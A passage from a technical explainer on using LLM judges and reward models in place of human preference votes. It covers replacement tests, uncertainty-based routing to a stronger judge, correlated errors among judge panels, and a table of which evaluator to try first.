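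The tolerance allows for the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose a judge matches the other annotators better than an expert does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 28 and equally well on 52. The judge does at least as well as the expert on 0.72 of the items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 0.80. With a tolerance of 0.2, the judge only has to beat 0.60, and its 12-point margin is barely significant in a single test. If it had the same result against each of three experts, it would still fail, because correcting for three tests sets a stricter threshold.

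Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. When the prompt included four solved examples, models also passed on a ninth, a set of rated summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority view there 68% of the time but didn't win against any of the three experts, even with a tolerance of 0.2. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 comparisons with about two votes each, so too little data may partly explain the failure.

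The result also depends heavily on the tolerance. Nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. Developers should therefore set the tolerance before they see any results.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, so it can't be used on most preference data, where each person votes on a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human votes on each, then replaces one vote with the judge's choice. It compares agreement within the mixed panel with agreement within the all-human panel, and repeats the process several hundred times. By default, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

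About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, agreement among people was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Replacing one person's vote with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing it with GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered agreement to 0.24.

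Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass overall but fail for one group. Four models passed on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

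Both tests use only the labels an evaluator gives, so they should work equally well for a reward model or perplexity. Reward model and perplexity scores almost never tie, so the developer has to leave out tied votes or choose how small a score gap counts as a tie.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a judge

In the example with 1,000 pairs, at least one evaluator was right on 760. Choosing the better evaluator for every pair would therefore give 76% accuracy, compared with 69% for the judge alone. In practice, the choice has to be made without knowing which evaluator is right. One approach is to use the reward model by default and call the judge only when the reward model's confidence is low.

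Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1. This reward model reads both answers together and predicts the difference between them. It also calculates how unfamiliar the pair is:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, Σ records which kinds of pair the training data covered poorly, and λ is a constant. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in training and rises for unfamiliar ones. If u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the choice. The system ignores the uncertainty that arises when two answers are familiar but almost equally good, because a stronger judge can't do much to resolve it.

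The table compares this routing with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Test | Share sent to judge | Routed by unfamiliarity | Routed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
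| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, about a quarter of the judge calls gave two thirds of the possible gain. On RM-Bench, a similar share required 44% of the calls. The savings in time are smaller than the savings in calls, because the judge takes longer on unfamiliar pairs. At 24.1% of calls on RewardBench, targeted routing took 540 seconds and random routing took 361. Targeted routing still reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

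Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a chatbot. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the judge handled 18% of the comparisons. Sending a similar share to the judge at random gave 28.5%. These gains are small, and LLM judges scored the chatbot's answers.

RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly test whether an evaluator prefers correct and safe answers, and DeepSeek-R1 was much better at this than this reward model. Routing helps predict human votes only if the judge predicts them better than the reward model does on the pairs it receives. On the PPE votes, the newest reward models did better than the judges tested, so a developer should check that the judge is better on those pairs before using routing. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to people, whose votes would improve the reward model's training data.

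### Why agreeing judges may add little

Amazon Science's August 2026 post *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* explains that judges with similar training or the same prompt may be repeating one mistake. Combining such judges may therefore do little to reduce errors, and even if eight out of ten choose answer A, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with a formula from survey statistics:

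effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges provide nine effective votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided only 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than 2.6.

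The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. These were not preference tasks, but Kohli found about two effective votes on RewardBench pairs as well.

The judge and reward model in the 1,000-pair example also tend to be wrong on the same pairs. They are both wrong on 240 pairs, compared with about 102 if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors is 0.63, so together they count as only about 1.2 independent votes.

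A panel can discount votes that repeat one another. In the paper behind Amazon's post, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the judges' yes-or-no votes with this formula:

P(votes | correct label) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if not. hⱼ reflects that judge's tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ reflects how much judges j and k tend to vote yes together beyond their separate tendencies. The method needs no human labels. It starts with a guess at each item's correct label, then estimates h and W from the guesses, uses them to improve the guesses, and repeats these two steps.

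Amazon Science reports these accuracies for ten judges:

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted by estimated accuracy | Adjusted for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Kohli found that better ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. The methods Kohli tested assumed independent errors, so the two results are compatible.

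The gains may be smaller for preferences. The most flexible version of the method lets the correlations differ between items whose correct label is yes and those whose correct label is no. When the two answers in a pair appear in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" are interchangeable, so the correlations should differ little between them. A simpler version, with one set of correlations, beat the weighted vote by 3 to 6 points in the paper's tests with six judges. Those tests used 1,000 to 3,000 items to learn the correlations, a practical number for a team with large logs of past judgements.

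A few human labels may improve an evaluation more than additional judges would. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, compared the two approaches on feedback about 366 student programs. A regression that used some human-checked data estimated feedback quality with a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best combination of 14 models. Most of those models approved nearly all the feedback, so combining them couldn't make up for the bad feedback they missed.

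Google recommends running at least two different models and comparing their scores. This is a sensible way to notice when an evaluator starts to drift, because a new disagreement shows that something has changed. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both models are right.

### Which signal to try first

These are starting points, and a test on the developer's own votes should override them. "Many votes" means tens of thousands from the same sort of people on the same sort of answers.

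| Situation | Try first | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many in-domain votes | Reward model trained on those votes | It can learn these voters' tastes and is cheap to run | Agreement on later votes, including answers from new models |
| Few votes | LLM judge with a written rubric | It needs no training data, so the votes can go towards testing it | Both answer orders, and a replacement test on about 100 pairs with three votes each |
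| Large volume | Reward model that sends unfamiliar pairs to a judge | Most pairs need no written judgement | Whether the judge beats the reward model on the pairs it receives |
| Fluency screening | Perplexity under one fixed model | It is cheap and can flag garbled text | Readers' ratings of a sample, and a separate filter for repetition |
| Training reward | Reward model with the best agreement on pairs from the model in training | It gives each new answer a score and rarely produces ties | Regular human comparisons of the trained model with the original |
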